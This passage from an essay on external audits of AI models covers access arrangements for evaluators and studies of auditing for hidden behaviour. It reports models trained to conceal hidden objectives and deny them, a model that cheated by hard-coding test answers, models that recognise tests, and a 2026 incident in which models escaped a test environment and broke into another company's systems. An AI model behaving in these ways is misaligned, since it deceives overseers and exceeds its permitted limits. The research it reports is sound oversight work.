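Most of the case for white-box access doesn't depend on explaining how a model works. Of the five techniques in the table that de facto white-box access makes possible, only mechanistic interpretability requires working out what the network is computing. An auditor would want the tasks Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023, such as finding a trojan's trigger, to be done.

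The two works are harder to reconcile where the audit paper discusses interpretability. Casper and his co-authors argued that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure does not exist, whereas black-box tests can only reveal failures that do. They cited early research on sparse autoencoders and studies of how networks perform simple tasks, the kind of work Casper had criticised as toy problems. They admitted that these methods were imperfect and that nobody had yet solved the problem of scaling them up, and they gave no example of using them to provide evidence that a large model lacked a particular failure. Interpretability is the only technique listed under the goal of transparency in their summary of the advantages of access, so that part of their case relied on tools Casper had found inadequate.

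The paper's more hopeful tone may be due to who worked on its section about interpretability. The list of contributions includes three researchers from Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, for that section. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who had helped solve Casper's two puzzles. Another was Lee Sharkey, later the first author of the review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. But Casper was also one of the paper's two central writers.

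### Protecting secrets

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or weights that other people could misuse. Casper and colleagues answered with safeguards of three sorts.

The technical safeguard is an interface that lets auditors run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. An auditor might still be able to reconstruct the model's weights from certain combinations of weights and activations, though sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless. Casper and his co-authors therefore wanted a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build an interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure.

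Auditors who need unrestricted access could instead work in a secure environment at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. By 2026 Charnock and colleagues favoured working on site, because a remote interface exposes login credentials to the internet, and anyone who obtained them might steal the weights or plant a trojan. On site, the developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and screen what they take away.

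The legal safeguards come largely from financial auditing, where auditors accept confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues pointed out that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Charnock and colleagues suggested a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some American bank examiners.

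None of this protects a company from embarrassment if auditors find that its safeguards don't work. Charnock and colleagues argued that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because finding such problems is the purpose of an assessment. A company that wants to avoid it has a reason to prefer a weak audit. Casper and colleagues warned that weak audits can do harm by giving regulators and the public false confidence in a system, and by helping companies look responsible without investing enough in safety. They concluded that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

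### What evaluators received in 2026

In mid-2026, evaluators still did most of their work through external interfaces. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the finished model and a version without guardrails. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

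In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but they could not query the model involved. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

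Apollo cited the 2024 audit paper but put more weight on timing and on the company around the model. It argued that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release, and that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. An evaluator could examine internal use and company controls without access to the model's activations. Apollo's remaining argument gives more reason to examine the model's internals. Models may recognise that they are being tested, which makes their outputs a less reliable guide to how they will behave elsewhere.

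According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" by 15 October, and METR will publish its results. Five days later, METR released a review it had carried out under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

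The phrase "employee-like" doesn't specify which employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving auditors the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This would presumably include experiments on a model's internals.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Their terms differ considerably:

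- Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the clearest access to internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's researchers will "analyze model internals". Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", as it explained in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In the first stage they receive selected models, checkpoints saved during training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records. OpenAI's list includes tools for independent testing but doesn't mention activations, gradients or fine-tuning.
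- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can generate outputs from checkpoints, read records of the training and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI has not specified whether those experiments may include fine-tuning. It has also provisionally agreed to a further test of its monitoring, which METR had outlined in an October proposal.
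- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab made clear that this is not comparable to an employee's access. The terms don't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. Transluce can ask for more, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report which requests it declined.

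Evaluators have therefore gained mostly outside-the-box access. These lists do not include gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning, which are the strongest part of the 2024 argument, and the explicit access to internals went to interpretability researchers.

OpenAI and its evaluators share control over what the public learns. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because Apollo's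 September argument was about those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

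## Whether internal access has helped auditors find hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that others have deliberately hidden in a model. Like Casper's trojan benchmark, the game has a known answer, so it can test his claims about access and about tools. When an auditor looks inside a model and finds nothing, it can be hard to tell whether the tools were poor or the model's internals contained little useful information.

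### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden objective was to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which imitate human judgements to score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 of these errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in fake articles and papers about an Oxford study. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

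The model also exploited the other five errors, and even new ones described only in a prompt. It had therefore learned to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it not to admit this when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received its weights and a large sample of training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was fake.

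| Team | Access | Route to the fake documents | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Looked at which features responded to a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Listed odd behaviours by chatting with the model, then looked for features that responded to the list | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Got hints out of the model by writing the first words of its answers, and searched the data for names and keywords | 10 |
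| 4 | Questions and answers only | Never found them | Over 70 |

The first three teams identified the objective. Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours that followed from it.

Team 1's 90-minute result is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it appears, because the organisers created that team after the fact. They had planned a single team with autoencoders, but split it in two after one member in New York solved the puzzle before most of the others, in California, had woken up. The 90 minutes are therefore the best individual result from a larger group. The rest of that group, Team 2, took three times as many person-hours as the team without autoencoders.

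Marks and colleagues also found that Team 1 hadn't needed the model. They gave Team 1's sentence to a small, separate program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it ranked a fake document 20th out of millions. Autoencoders did beat this kind of search in some later tests, though by then the researchers knew what they were looking for. When they fed the model a conversation in which it had slipped chocolate into a recipe, the relevant feature activated, whereas a search for similar text usually failed.

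Training data helped teams solve the game more than autoencoders did. Team 3 was allowed to use the weights but only questioned the model, so in practice its access differed from Team 4's only in the training data. Even that comparison is imperfect, since Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. The puzzle could also be solved by questions alone, because the model would describe the errors to anyone who thought to ask about the Oxford study. The game is good evidence for the value of what Casper and his co-authors called outside-the-box access. It doesn't show how much the weights help by themselves, because no team had weights without data. Real training data will also rarely contain documents that spell out a model's hidden objective.

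### An AI investigator and 56 models

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human auditors. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

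The 56 models covered 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method gave the model examples of good denials to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

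The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for an unusual way of sampling from the target, such as having it continue raw text outside any conversation. The same techniques gave no improvement without the helper.

White-box tools helped on only one group of models. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, it stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. The black-box tools were also limited. They worked best on document-trained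 models, where continuing raw text closely resembles the training, and no tool of any kind helped much on the hardest group.

A tool could also produce the right evidence without the agent identifying the hidden behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Sometimes a tool distracted the agent. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. Agents also neglected good tools, and never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

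Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, found a similar weakness in a small language model that wrote reports on 60 policy passages. Adding evidence from another model's internals raised the number of citations per report from about four to ten, but reviewers found the reports less well grounded in the passages. When Yoo substituted internal evidence from a different passage, the model cited it almost as often. Internal evidence was unlikely to help much with reading a policy, so the result is weak evidence about audits of models, but it is a reason not to treat the number of citations of internal evidence as a sign of rigour.

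AuditBench's results mainly show how well current tools work when a current agent uses them, and they support Casper's 2023 complaint. They are much weaker evidence against internal access. The five white-box tools read or steered activations, and none used gradients or fine-tuning, on which most of the 2024 case for white-box audits rests. The black-box tools also had a helper model to write their prompts, while most of the white-box tools ran on a fixed set of generic prompts. Some of the black-box techniques need more than a chat window, so an auditor limited to chat would have lost the best tools too.

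### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool can seem useful merely because nobody questioned the model properly. If a model will explain its behaviour when asked, an auditor gains nothing by learning the same thing from its activations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and present a benchmark built to control for it.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. In one scenario, the model sees ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, but the rule depends on only one to four of those facts. Some copies learned to explain their decisions with the true rule, some learned to give a false rule based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and tried to predict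 its other decisions.

Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues proved that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures what the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. If the explanation gives the whole rule away, this is zero and no tool can help. Tools have room to help when the explanation is missing or false.

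The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| What the investigator used | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| The decisions and the best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| The decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

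Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when it told the truth and did harm when it didn't. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient methods, which measure how strongly each fact pushes the decision, improved the investigator's results by three to five points over seeing ten decisions alone. When the investigator saw only three decisions, the best gradient method added about ten points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Looking into why, Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended largely on whether a fact mattered to the decision, while scores from several other tools depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it.

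This result is some of the better evidence for white-box access, since computing gradients requires it. It also supports Casper's low opinion of mechanistic tools. The gains are modest, though. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions scored between 76% and 79% without access to the model's internals. However, the program was written with knowledge of the form the rule took, which a real auditor would seldom have.

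### Planted and natural behaviour

Auditors want to find behaviour that nobody intended, but all these experiments used behaviour that researchers had just planted, which may look quite different inside the model. Marks and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both acknowledged this weakness.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the way a behaviour is planted in a model affects whether white-box tools can detect it. The team included Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped solve Casper's two puzzles. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four white-box tools, one of which was an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer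 questions about another model's activations).

The oracle's output revealed the quirk 41% of the time on average. When the researchers blended the quirk into a stage of the developer's own training, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise, the figure was only 11%. It was 16% for models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of training methods varied between quirks, so no single correction would make the older results realistic. Most of the better results also required comparing the model with its original version, as the best entries in the competition on Casper's trojans had done.

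Tests on planted behaviours may also underrate white-box tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training had damaged some of the models in these benchmarks. Many of the Pando models had become worse at conversation, and their reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When the researchers retrained 80 of them more gently, one white-box tool improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability, so Pando may have underrated that tool.

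Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. White-box tools helped an AI auditor discover the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the auditor worse at discovering an age bias. Questioning alone worked best when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Whether white-box tools appear to help in a benchmark can therefore depend on which behaviour its designers chose and how they trained it into the model.

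In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour instead of planting it, and edited the prompts to look for its causes. In one case a Google model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading variables. They collected many edits of this kind, some of which changed the behaviour a great deal and some of which hardly affected it. They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict from the conversation which edits had large effects, with or without a tool for reading the first model's activations.

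Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a newer method that describes activations in ordinary language all failed to improve the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, so he had little reason to want them to fail. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the part of the prompt responsible for it. The researchers checked only the newer method's descriptions for a connection between the two, and almost never found one.

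Karvonen and colleagues think similar tools had done better in auditing games because a planted quirk can make the activations represent something unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word that never appears in it. Natural behaviours are often triggered by something in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

The argument is plausible, but their own test is biased the other way. It includes only behaviours that someone could explain by editing a prompt. A hidden objective acquired in training might not be one of them, but it could still leave odd traces in a model's activations. The study also excluded steering, because changing the model comes too close to running the experiment, and it did not test gradients. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can find the right answer by trying the edit, so the test can't show whether auditors need internal access.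 Its negative result concerns three current tools.

### Fine-tuning as a stress test

The most direct evidence that internal access helps auditors comes from a study that didn't try to interpret models, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Che and colleagues asked how an auditor could estimate a model's worst behaviour. Testing prompts can only set a lower bound on how bad that behaviour could be, because somebody may later find a more effective prompt. They therefore altered models' activations or weights, much as engineers test bridges under heavier loads than they expect in use.

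Researchers tried to recover dangerous knowledge from 65 models that had been trained to suppress it. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based attacks. They then compared fine-tuning with an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers had not been allowed to see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore usually get a cautious estimate of its worst behaviour, but the five exceptions show that the estimate can be too low.

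The estimate can also be much too cautious. Some models revealed little under any of the prompt attacks but a great deal after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result is the right warning if the developer plans to publish the weights, but it may greatly overstate the danger if users will only send prompts. Milder tampering tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

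The 65 models are less varied than they sound, because all of them derive from one modest language model and 64 are snapshots from eight training methods. But the problem of planted behaviour affects this study less, because the researchers planted only the suppression of knowledge that the model had learned in its ordinary training.

This result is good evidence for the value of access, but it didn't depend on interpretability. The question was also narrower than in the auditing games. The researchers knew which knowledge they were looking for and measured how easily it came back, whereas Anthropic's four teams had to work out what was wrong with the model.
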